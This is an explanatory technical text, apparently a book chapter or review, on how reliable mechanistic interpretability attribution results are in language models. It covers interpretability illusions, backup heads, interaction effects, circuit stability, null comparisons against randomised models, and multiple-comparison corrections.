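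Makelov and colleagues found the illusion in GPT-2 small's John and Mary task. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that changes the output in a desired way when patched. They found one that seemed to carry information about the names' positions, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. MLPs are especially prone to this because they have more neurons than outputs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected from the output.

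Makelov and colleagues confirmed with further experiments that the model does use a direction in the residual stream to carry the same position information. They argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. They also found the illusion in factual recall, where it could explain why editing a fact can work in layers that don't seem to store that fact.

Alternatively, the MLP may really contain two directions that carry the information and normally cancel each other. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely as a general explanation. Their results suggest that such directions exist in every MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream, and it would be strange for a model to have so many perfectly balanced pairs.

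Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition is too broad. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under it. They also argue that the cases found in practice result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but they acknowledge that the examples have advanced the field.

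Their objection is a good reason not to reject a direction merely because much of it is disconnected. Suppose the activation is (3, 1) on prompt A and (−3, −1) on prompt B, and the output is again the second number. Most of the direction (3, 1)/√10 is disconnected, but the activation varies along it, and patching along it has the same effect as patching the whole activation. In the earlier example, the two patches had different effects. This shows that the patch along v changed the output in a way the component normally doesn't, though it doesn't settle whether "illusion" is the right word.

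### When the shared direction is the mechanism

Removing u can also delete what the researcher is looking for. The position direction in the John and Mary task is a likely example. In the known circuit, several S-inhibition heads influence several name movers, possibly by writing the same signal to this direction. If so, projecting out the direction would lower the scores of all the edges between these heads, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the heads aren't connected.

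Unlike the coordinate along a nuisance direction, the coordinate along u should carry the relevant information. It should change when the names swap positions, and swapping only that coordinate between prompts should change the answer in the predicted way. On prompts where no name repeats, the signal should be weak or absent. A mean activation would fail the first test because it doesn't depend on the order of the names.

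If u passes, the evidence supports a claim about a group, such as "these heads write a position signal that the name movers use". A claim that one of the heads feeds one particular name mover needs more evidence, such as a remainder that affects that name mover and not the others. There may be no such remainder, because a signal that several heads write and several heads read doesn't need a separate connection for each pair.

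## Effects that appear only when components are changed together

If several heads write the same signal, the model may keep working when one of them is missing. Suppose components A and B each have an activation of 1 when they carry the signal and 0 when they don't, and the model needs only one of them. This is the logical function OR, and a smooth formula for it is

M = A + B − AB.

When both components are active, M = 1. Ablating either one alone leaves M at 1 because the other still carries the signal, but ablating both lowers it to 0. The slope of M with respect to A is 1 − B, which is 0 here, so both gradient attributions are also 0. These scores are exactly right, even though A and B are the only components that produce the behaviour. The same thing happened inside a single head when the softmax moved attention between two positions with the same value.

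Suppose the model also has a component C that is active but affects nothing. C has the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as the backup B. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to prove that no score based only on these three quantities, measured in the intact model, can always distinguish a backup from an irrelevant component. A more accurate gradient can't solve this, because actually ablating B or C alone has the same effect.

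Patching in the other direction can help. If the corrupted prompt switches off both A and B, each has a slope of 1, while C's slope is still 0. The estimated effects of A and B add up to 2, but restoring both components raises M by only 1.

### The interaction between two changes

The non-additive interaction between two changes needs four runs of the model:

I = M(both changed) − M(only A changed) − M(only B changed) + M(neither changed).

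In the OR example, the interaction for ablation is 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. For restoring the components in the corrupted run, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Ablating and restoring give the same result because both calculations use the same four runs. If the behaviour needs both components, so that M = AB, the interaction is +1.

A value of +1 can also come from two components in series. Suppose B copies A and the output copies B. Ablating A, B or both lowers M from 1 to 0, so I = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. Every component in this model is linear, but ablating B overwrites the effect on B of ablating A. If ablating two components together does less damage than the sum of the separate ablations, the behaviour may need both as separate inputs, or one may feed the other.

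Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, relate the interaction to second derivatives for two edges that enter the same target at the same token position. Let u be the target's input in the clean run, and let d₁ and d₂ be the changes that the two edges carry. Then

I = ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ d₁ᵀ H(u + s d₁ + r d₂) d₂ ds dr,

where H is the Hessian of the metric with respect to the target's input. The derivation applies the fundamental theorem of calculus twice. Integrating over r gives the effect of the second change while the first is held at strength s. Integrating over s then adds up how that effect varies as the first change grows. For small changes H is nearly constant, and the interaction is approximately d₁ᵀ H(u) d₂, the joint term that first-order scores omit.

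Even this term can miss a large interaction. The function M = min(1, A + B) gives the same four values as the OR formula, so its interaction is also −1. But it is flat around A = B = 1, so all its derivatives there are zero. Its slope changes only along the line A + B = 1, and derivatives at the starting point carry no information about that change. The four-run definition still works, and as Tan and colleagues point out, it doesn't require the function to be smooth.

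The interaction also depends on the metric. In the angle-bracket example, ablating one of the two subcomponents with the largest attributions lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.158, and ablating the other lowered it to 0.243. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated both together, the probability fell to 0.046. The two separate drops add up to 0.693, but the joint drop is 0.501, so the interaction is about +0.19.

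The result changes if we use the odds, p/(1 − p). The first ablation divides the odds by 6.4 and the second by 3.8, so two independent effects would divide them by about 24. The joint ablation divides them by 25. The ablations therefore barely interact in log-odds, where products become sums. Probabilities can't fall below zero, which makes the second ablation look weaker than it is. A claim that two components interact is therefore incomplete without the metric.

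### Splitting a function into mean, single and pairwise terms

An ablation compares each activation with a single replacement. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in a post on the Generalized Cumulant Product Decomposition (GCPD), instead average over many replacements drawn from data. They split a function of two inputs into

f(x, y) = mean + (x term) + (y term) + (pair term).

The mean is the average of f over the data. The x term is how much the average changes when x takes its actual value and y still varies, and the y term is the same with the roles swapped. The pair term is everything left over. For example, suppose x and y are independent and each is 1 half of the time:

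| Term | AND at (1, 1) | OR at (1, 1) | XOR at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| x term | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| y term | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pair term | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| Value of f | 1 | 1 | 1 |

AND and OR have identical single terms and differ only in the mean and the pair term. The single terms for OR are no longer zero, because the average includes cases where the other component is absent. For XOR, knowing one input alone doesn't help predict the output, so the pair term accounts for the whole departure from the mean.

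If x and y are correlated in the data, the pair term also subtracts the interaction that is typical for the dataset. For f = xy it becomes

(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) − cov(x, y),

where bars denote averages and cov is the covariance. Strictly, this split for one input is the Generalized Wick Product Decomposition, and the GCPD is the version for averages. The GCPD writes the average of f as its average when x and y are drawn independently, plus a generalised covariance. This covariance is zero for any function if x and y are independent in the data, including AND and OR. A small value is therefore not evidence that x and y don't interact on a particular input.

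The effect of changing a larger group of components together has a term for every subset of the group. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads, and testing all of them may still miss some effects. If any one of three components suffices for a behaviour, ablating one or two of them changes nothing, so their pairwise interactions around the intact model are all zero. The behaviour changes only when all three are ablated.

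MacLeod and colleagues suggest a quicker check: ablate a whole set of components together and compare the effect with the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. A difference shows that some components in the set interact, but not which ones. If the two are equal, either there are no interactions or they cancel out.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Gong and colleagues ran this check on the John and Mary circuit, using the three main name movers and eight backup heads that earlier researchers had identified. They set the heads' outputs to zero and measured the fall in the logit difference, which was 2.57 in the intact model:

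| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

They report that a random set of the same size was roughly additive, but give no exact figure. The interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, more than half of the joint effect. Even accurate scores for single heads would not include this interaction. Ablating both groups together still leaves about half of the logit difference, so other parts of the model also support the answer.

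The backup heads probably explain only part of the model's recovery after the name movers are ablated. In the intact model, the name movers directly add 2.52 to the logit difference, the backups add 0.57, and the other 133 heads subtract 0.77. After the ablation, the backups add 1.68 and the other heads add 0.39. The other heads' contribution therefore rose by about 1.2, slightly more than the backups' 1.1, although Gong and colleagues emphasise the backups. Some of that 1.2 could come from heads that normally reduce the logit difference and reduce it less after the ablation.

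A separate experiment confirms that the backups' response matters. When the researchers ablated the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by another 0.57.

To find backups, Gong and colleagues score each head by how much its ablation effect grows once the name movers are gone. They also tried taking the difference between gradient scores in the two states. The table gives the area under the curve for identifying the eight known backups, where 0.5 is chance level:

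| Score | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0.650 | 0.767 | 0.911 |
| AtP* | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |
| Real ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 |

Gradients measured in both states found the backups almost as well as real ablation did. Their failure in the intact model therefore comes mostly from measuring only one state, not from the first-order approximation. A researcher could look for backups with two rounds of gradient attribution, which would take little extra compute.

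The method requires knowing which heads to ablate first. When Gong and colleagues ablated other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the area fell to about 0.40. The test also favours the method because earlier researchers had identified the backups by ablating the name movers. With a second reference set of five heads, chosen without any such ablation, the method still scored 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

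The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with the amount of repair each head performed, in 12 tests covering four types of head. The correlation was positive in 11 tests, but averaged only about 0.12. In eight other models, they ablated the main induction heads together with ten more heads chosen by each method. On average, ablating the heads chosen by their method did 6.7 times as much damage as ablating randomly chosen heads, but ablating those chosen by AtP* scores from the intact model did 6.9 times as much.

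### Two edges into the same target

Two edges into the same target can interact even if neither affects the other. Suppose the target multiplies the two numbers in its input, and the input is (0, 0). If one edge adds (2, 0) and another adds (0, 3), neither changes the product alone, but together they raise it to 6. If the second edge adds (3, 0) instead, there is no interaction. The target's Hessian is the same in both cases, so whether two edges interact depends on the changes they make to the input.

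The formula for edge attribution patching has no term for effects that appear only when edges are changed together. As Tan and colleagues explain, the integrated-gradients version can include some of this joint effect because it averages gradients along a path. But it divides the effect among the scores of single edges, so a researcher can't tell which pairs of edges produced it.

Their derivation shows that such interactions are possible but does not establish how large they are in trained models. The experimental evidence is indirect. They trained a graph neural network, which combines information from neighbouring edges, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. On 16 held-out cases, most of them from InterpBench, making the network judge each edge separately lowered the median area under the curve from 0.946 to 0.926. It also lowered the median share of correct edges from 53 to 38 per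 cent when they limited each predicted circuit to the size of the true one.

Information about neighbouring edges therefore helps this network, but interactions may not be the reason. The information could also help by indicating which neighbours look important. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients scores edges separately, yet it had a higher median area than the graph network. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison doesn't establish why the extra information helps.

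### How nearly additive are sparse autoencoder features?

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how well the separate effects of learned features predict their joint effects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token position. They removed random subsets of these features, left everything else in the activation unchanged, and ran the rest of the model. They did this for 384 subsets per prompt, using 256 to fit a model of the effects and 128 to test it.

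Their additivity residual is

(variance that the best additive model leaves unexplained) / (total variance),

where the variance is over random subsets of the features. In the OR example, the metric is 1 for three of the four subsets, so its variance is 3/16. The pair term contributes 1/16, which gives a residual of one third. The residual is also one third for AND, and it is 1 for XOR.

The median residual was positive in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, as expected, because the later layers are nonlinear and the residual can't be negative. But many of the medians were small. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median was 0.022, so adding up the separate effects explained about 98 per cent of the variance. Across 18 combinations of model and behaviour, the additive predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.978 with the results for new subsets. Including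 pairwise effects raised this to 0.996.

These good results depend partly on the choice of features. Ma and colleagues mixed the 16 contributions into 16 new ones that spanned the same directions and had the same total. This increased the residual in all 18 comparisons, and raised it to 0.120 in the Mistral example. Separate scores are therefore more useful for sparse autoencoder features than for an arbitrary description of the same activation.

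Features' individual effects predicted the results much less accurately when the researchers combined features to steer answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Predictions made by adding the individual effects had a rank correlation of 0.587 with the actual results, and including pairwise terms raised it to 0.779. A researcher who adjusts several features together should test the combination.

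A small residual also doesn't rule out redundancy. Suppose the behaviour survives if any one of the 16 features remains. It fails only when all 16 are removed, which is one of 65,536 subsets, and a sample of 384 would include that subset less than 1 per cent of the time. The residual could be close to zero because other features cause most of the variation, even though these 16 produce the behaviour.

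### Six subcomponents or 150

In the OR example, ablating components separately hides effects that appear when they are ablated together. Joint ablation can also hide effects. Suppose M = H − P + Q, with H = 1 and P = Q = 10, so M = 1. Ablating P and Q together leaves M at 1 because their contributions cancel, so H looks like the whole circuit. But ablating only Q lowers M to −9.

Bushnaq and colleagues found evidence of a similar problem in their explanation of "The princess lost her crown". They looked for the smallest set of parameter subcomponents that still predicted "her" after "lost", and tried three ways of masking the rest. Plain masking removes all of them completely. Random masking removes each by a random amount. Adversarial masking uses an optimiser to choose the amounts that damage the prediction most.

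The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. For the matching prompt about a prince, it gives "his" a probability of 0.512. The pruned graphs gave these probabilities for the correct word:

| Prediction and pruning method | Subcomponents | Plain | Random | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "her", plain | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| "her", adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
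| "his", adversarial | 160 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.383 |

The six-part graph is easy to interpret. Four subcomponents carry information about the princess's gender to the position of "lost", and two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. These six are almost exactly the subcomponents with the largest attributions in the main pathways of the 150-part graph. The small graph also predicts "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". A researcher could easily take all this as confirming the mechanism.

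The six subcomponents predict "her" much more confidently than the full model does. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the small graph leaves out both the computations that favour other words and those that hold them back. The prediction collapses when the optimiser restores the right combination of missing subcomponents. Pruning with random masks produced a graph of 14 subcomponents, but this also gave "her" a probability below 0.0005 under adversarial masking.

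The six-part graph for the prince prompt predicts "his", even when the researchers run it on the princess prompt. Male pronouns may therefore be the model's default, and one of the missing computations might be the one that uses information about a female subject to override it. The larger graphs for the two prompts share 95 subcomponents at the same positions, including those that respond to "lost".

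The angle-bracket example is better evidence that plain masking hides important parts, because an ordinary ablation shows that the full model needs them. Ablating a group of subcomponents in the first of the two middle attention layers lowered the full model's probability for the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same group from the pruned graph left the probability at about 1.000 under plain masking, but lowered it to 0.021 under adversarial masking.

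A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour when everything else is removed, and complete if it also includes the other parts that affect the behaviour. In the OR example, A alone is sufficient but not complete, because ablating it in the full model has no effect. The six-part graph is sufficient for "her" in the same limited sense. The usual test of faithfulness also replaces everything outside the circuit at once, so a high score is evidence of sufficiency but not of completeness.

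Gong and colleagues tested completeness by removing the name movers from both the full model and a circuit, then comparing the resulting changes in logit difference. For the circuit without backups, the gap between the two changes was 0.47. Adding the eight heads their method ranked highest reduced the gap to 0.24, while adding random heads gave a gap of 0.50. The hand-made circuit with its documented backups had a gap of 0.30, so it is also incomplete by this measure.

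### How much robustness to demand

Adversarial masking may be too strict a test of completeness. Suppose 100 subcomponents have no role in a behaviour, but half happen to raise the metric by 0.1 and half lower it by 0.1. If each is kept with probability ½, their total effect is usually within about 0.5 of zero. An optimiser can keep only the 50 that lower the metric, for a total of −5. The prediction might then fail because of many tiny effects that normally cancel, even if the circuit contains every part with a real role.

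Bushnaq and colleagues raise this problem and say they have no fully satisfying answer. The probability below 0.0005 shows that the six-part graph isn't robust, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from missing mechanisms and how much from interference. Some of the 150 subcomponents might be there mainly to resist the optimiser. The larger graph isn't fully robust either, since its probability falls from 1.000 to 0.443, and the researchers don't claim to understand all of it.

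The robustness requirement is meant to ensure that explanations of different inputs can be combined. If one set of subcomponents, S₁, explains one prompt and another set, S₂, explains a second, a model that keeps both sets should still behave correctly on both prompts. Plain masking doesn't test this, because it checks S₁ only when every subcomponent outside S₁ is removed, including those in S₂. In the extreme case, a researcher could invent a separate component for each training example, each producing the right output only for that example. Every component would pass the plain masking test, but together they would form a lookup table with no connection to how the model works.

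Bushnaq and colleagues suggest choosing how much robustness to require based on the ablations a researcher realistically expects to perform and the inputs they expect to use. Someone who wants to combine the explanations for the princess and prince prompts could keep both sets of subcomponents and check that the model still predicts "her" for the first prompt and "his" for the second. This would require much less than robustness to every combination of ablations an optimiser can find, but it would directly test the intended use.

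## How much weight a noisy attribution result can bear

An attribution score is usually an average over a few dozen or a few hundred prompts, and different prompts would have given a different number. If the score has standard deviation s across prompts, its average over n prompts has a standard error of s/√n, so using four times as many prompts halves this sampling noise.

Adding prompts doesn't remove a confound, which is anything other than the claimed mechanism that could produce the same score. Row effects and shared directions are both confounds for the claim that one head acts on another in particular. Suppose an edge has no specific effect, but a row effect raises its average score to 0.2, and the standard deviation across prompts, s, is 1. With 25 prompts the standard error is 0.2, so the score looks like noise. With 2,500 prompts it is 0.02, which puts the same score ten standard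 errors from zero, but the researcher has only measured the row effect more precisely.

Approximation error can behave the same way. In the saturated softmax example, the gradient predicted about a fifteenth of the real effect, and it would be similarly wrong on every prompt where the head is as saturated. Zhang and Wang bound this kind of error instead of averaging, but they have to estimate one of the bound's constants from three points along each patch. The bound held for 82 per cent of the component–prompt pairs they checked in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

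### Screening thousands of edges

Suppose a researcher scores 10,000 edges, of which 50 belong to the mechanism, and selects those that score above a cut-off. If that selects 80 per cent of the real edges and 1 per cent of the other 9,950, the researcher ends up with 40 real edges and about 100 false ones. Only 29 per cent of the selected edges are real, because so few of the scored edges belonged to the mechanism in the first place.

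The researcher then repeats the screening on new prompts and keeps the edges that pass both times. If the errors were due to chance, about 32 real edges and one false one remain, so 97 per cent are real. If a stable confound caused the false alarms, all 100 false edges pass again, and the share of real edges stays at 29 per cent at best. Even if only 10 of the 100 come from a confound, the repeat raises the share to about 75 per cent instead of 97.

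Repeating an attribution experiment removes only the errors that the repeat doesn't share with the original. Using new names in the same sentence template addresses chance, but not a confound that depends on where the names appear. A different template could address both. Running the patches instead of estimating their effects with gradients removes approximation error but not row effects.

### How noise limits a correlation

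Noise can also make a good method look bad. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that reflects stable differences between components. The correlation between two repeated measurements estimates this reliability if their noise is independent.

Suppose a researcher compares attribution scores, with reliability r₁, with measured ablation effects, with reliability r₂. Independent noise adds to both variances but not to the covariance, so

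measured correlation = (true correlation) × √(r₁r₂).

With reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, the expected measured correlation is at most √0.4, or about 0.63, even if the true correlation is perfect. A measured correlation of 0.55 would then imply a true one of about 0.87. Averaging over four times as many prompts would raise the first reliability from 0.5 to 0.8 and the limit from about 0.63 to 0.8.

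The formula fails if the two sets of scores share noise. When researchers compute both sets on the same prompts, an unusual prompt can raise both, and the measured correlation can exceed the limit. High reliability also doesn't rule out confounds, because a stable row effect produces the same scores every time.

### How much circuits change

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much attribution results vary. They began with exact edge effects in GPT-2 small, computed without gradient approximation. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. For edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the average effect.

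They conclude that the gradient adds a lot of noise. However, their figures show that EAP scores generally vary less than the exact effects in absolute terms, and that the average EAP scores are smaller by an even larger factor. For example, an edge with an exact average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 might have an EAP average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Part of the higher relative noise may therefore come from EAP underestimating the effects, which more prompts wouldn't correct.

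The researchers then built circuits with EAP-IG for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two Llama models with a billion parameters. For the bootstrap, they made 100 datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed. They also tried new datasets and paraphrased prompts. In the table, overlap is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

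| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of 20 edges, an overlap of 0.56 means they share about 14 edges. The circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small.

New datasets gave more stable circuits than the bootstrap, which is surprising because two fresh samples should differ about as much as two bootstrap samples of the same size. Some other difference between the set-ups probably explains this. The mix of tasks differed, because the researchers made no paraphrases for subject–verb agreement, a task on which their Llama circuits had high errors.

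Changing the settings had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG gave circuits for the greater-than task with errors of 19 and 20 per cent. One version used sums and average activations, and the other used medians and activations from corrupted prompts. The first circuit had 28 edges and the second had 10, but they shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The difference in size explains only some of the low overlap, which would have been 0.36 if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one.

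The results for the John and Mary task are harder to interpret. Overlap fell as low as 0.071, or one shared edge, but these circuits had only 3 to 12 edges, and their answers differed from the model's on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Few researchers would accept such a circuit as an explanation even if it were stable. On subject–verb agreement, all seven settings produced circuits that had an overlap above 0.5 with a typical circuit, but their answers differed from the model's on about three quarters of prompts. Stability and faithfulness therefore need separate tests, because a circuit can be stable without being faithful to the model.

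Some of the instability comes from turning scores into a list of edges. Suppose two edges have average scores of 1.00 and 0.98, each with a standard error of 0.1, and the circuit can include only one of them. Their order reverses in about 44 per cent of samples, so the circuit keeps changing even though the scores hardly do. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all edges equally and might miss a stable core. Reporting how often each edge appears across the resamples would reveal one.

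They suggest calling a circuit stable only if at least 100 bootstrap samples give an average overlap above 0.8, and describe this threshold as tentative. The average overlap in their own bootstrap experiment was well below 0.8.

### When variation is informative

A circuit can also change because the model processes the prompts differently. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, uses this kind of variation to study what a model has learned. Sun scores every edge by how much ablating it changes performance, then compares the edge rankings between tasks. Ranking all the edges instead of choosing a set avoids the jumps that a cut-off creates.

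In one case study, Gemma-2-2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gives 64 combinations of lengths. When Sun grouped combinations whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, there were about five groups, including problems with a longer first number, a longer second number, and numbers of equal length. At a threshold of 0.4, all the combinations fell into one group, so the model seems to use some of the same parts for all of them.

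Addition gives the same answer in either order, so a model that had fully learned it should do equally well on 5-digit plus 3-digit problems and 3-digit plus 5-digit ones. Reversing the lengths changed Gemma's accuracy, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This independent evidence makes it more plausible that the differences between circuits are real.

The threshold of 0.6 is hard to interpret without a measure of reliability. If two sets of prompts for the same combination gave rankings with a correlation of only 0.65, a correlation of 0.6 between combinations would be nearly as high as the noise allows. The position of the plus sign is another possible explanation, because it comes later when the first number is longer. A good control would compare problems in which the plus sign is in the same place.

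### A method designed for consistency

*Beyond Patching* tries to reduce the variation at the source. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, averages over paraphrases and then keeps the directions that many prompts have in common:

1. Take 100 instances of a task with five paraphrases each, compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights, and average it over each set of paraphrases.
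2. For the attention heads in each layer, and separately for the MLP, stack the 100 averaged gradients into a matrix. Use singular value decomposition to find the perpendicular directions that account for most of its squared size, and keep enough of them to cover 95 per cent.
3. Score each head or MLP matrix by its share of those directions, adjusted for its number of weights, multiplied by how consistently the gradients in its block point the same way.

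For the two gradients (5, 1) and (5, −1), the first direction accounts for 50 of the total squared size of 52, or 96 per cent. The method keeps that direction and drops the second, where the gradients have opposite signs.

These are weight gradients, like those in Ye's experiments, not the gradient attributions used in most other papers. The method computes its scores without corrupted prompts. On GPT-2 small, it matched or beat the EAP methods on the six tasks in the main comparison. Its ten highest-ranked heads for the John and Mary task were all in the known 26-head circuit, as were EAP-IG's. Ranking by the size of the same gradients did little better than chance, so the decomposition seems to add something.

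The evidence for consistency is weaker. The main experiments in *Beyond Patching* test how quickly the output changes as researchers patch the highest-ranked heads, not how often new paraphrases produce the same ranking. Averaging five paraphrases reduces independent noise by a factor of about 2.2, but this would help other methods too. A researcher could test whether the decomposition itself improves consistency by giving every method the same paraphrases and comparing how much each method's rankings overlap across new sets. The method would also keep any confounding direction common to all the prompts, such as one that responds to their grammar.

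### Null comparisons

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares this to interpretability methods that find explanations in networks that have learned nothing. In an early example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of image classifiers and found that some heatmaps still looked plausible.

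The paper turns this into a statistical test. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on B randomised models and calculates

p = (1 + number of randomised results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 randomised models match or exceed the real result, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none of 20 randomised models matches or exceeds it, p is 1/21, or about 0.048.

In one experiment, researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised versions of BERT.

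The randomised comparison has to match the claim. Different comparisons rule out different explanations:

| Null comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Randomise all the weights | Any network with this design would give the result |
| Randomise the weights but keep the token embeddings | The embeddings already contain the result |
| Randomise one block | The result doesn't depend on what that block learned |
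| Shuffle the labels | The analysis would find a pattern for any labels |
| Use random circuits of equal size | Any circuit with this many edges would do as well |
| Use prompts without the behaviour | The score has nothing to do with the behaviour |

A probe can predict the locations of places from their names using only the token embeddings of Pythia-160M, explaining about 45 per cent of the variance. Passing the embeddings through randomised layers reduced this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. The difference between the trained and randomised results is therefore better evidence of what the layers learned than the trained result alone.

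A researcher can shuffle labels for attribution scores by swapping the correct and incorrect names on a random half of the prompts. The metric changes sign on those prompts, so a consistent effect averages out. A row effect would still pass this test because it also depends on the correct labels.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests testing attribution methods by how well their scores correlate with the effects of real interventions, in both trained and randomised models. Similar correlations in the two models wouldn't count against attribution patching, because it should predict the effects of patches in a randomised network too. If it does, accurate scores aren't evidence of a learned mechanism. To support a claim about a mechanism, the researcher would need to compare the models on something the mechanism should affect, such as how much of the effect passes through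 a particular edge.

Learned features need similar checks before researchers use them to explain an attribution graph. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders fitted to trained and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described what activates each feature, and each description's score measured how well it picked out the tokens that activate the feature. The scores were often similar for trained and randomised models, especially the larger ones. They fell almost to chance in a control that gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

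The randomised models probably score well because many of their features respond to only one or a few tokens, which makes them easy to describe. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens. A graph with clearly labelled features may therefore describe little more than the words in the prompt. Heap and colleagues did not test gradient attributions, so this is evidence about a graph's labels, not its edges.

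### Tests for whole circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed tests of whether a circuit has the properties that researchers usually claim. There are three strict tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher.
- Independence: after the circuit has been patched out, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
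- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

Researchers applied three tests to six circuits. Two of the circuits came from transformers built to run a known program, and both passed every test. The induction circuit, which continues repeated text, passed independence and minimality. A circuit for completing Python documentation passed only minimality. The John and Mary and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three tests.

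Failing the equivalence test can mean little, because the test counts how often the circuit outscores the model but ignores the margin. A circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model would fail. The minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the edges from the John and Mary circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, without much loss of faithfulness. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that the John and Mary circuit is also missing parts.

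Shi and colleagues also ran easier tests of whether a proposed circuit was more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits, using a sample of 100. Beating exactly 90 of the 100 could be luck, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 to pass at the usual 5 per cent level. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary, even though they failed the strict tests.

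Removing a circuit was a less dependable test. When the replacement activations came from corrupted prompts, patching out the John and Mary circuit or the greater-than circuit did more damage than patching out the entire model. This didn't happen when the replacements were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit.

Beating random circuits doesn't show that a circuit's connections are specific, because a circuit made of the components with the largest outputs would probably beat most random ones anyway. A stricter comparison would use random circuits whose components come from the same layers and have outputs of similar size.

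A result's distance from a null comparison depends on how much the null varies as well as on the size of the effect, so it doesn't measure importance. *Beyond Patching* reports that restoring the directions of two heads linked to comparing numbers raised the correct logit difference by 0.32, which was 79.5 standard deviations above random groups of the same size. Restoring a group linked to the John and Mary task raised it by 0.67, but this was only 3.6 standard deviations above random groups. The random groups in the first comparison must have varied much less.

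### Many comparisons and flexible analyses

When researchers test many edges, some will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so for 10,000 edges a level of 0.05 becomes 0.000005. Shi and colleagues used it when testing the edges of a circuit for minimality.

The correction can also remove most of the real edges. If the errors in the screening example are normally distributed, a Bonferroni cut-off would almost eliminate false finds but would find only about 5 of the 50 real edges instead of 40. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of selected edges that are false. With that limit set at 5 per cent, it would find about 13 real edges and, on average, fewer than one false edge. With four times as many prompts, even the Bonferroni cut-off would find about 49 of the real edges.

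The correction also affects how many randomised models a researcher needs. The smallest possible p from 100 models is about 0.01, and reaching 0.000005 would take almost 200,000. A researcher can instead compare each real score with the highest score of any edge in each randomised model. This needs fewer models, and it accounts for all 10,000 comparisons at once provided the scores are on comparable scales.

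None of these corrections deals with confounds, which can produce an extremely small p.

Selecting edges by their scores also makes those scores look too large. If 1,000 edges have no effect and each score has a standard error of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.32 on average. Remeasuring the selected edge on new prompts gives a fairer estimate.

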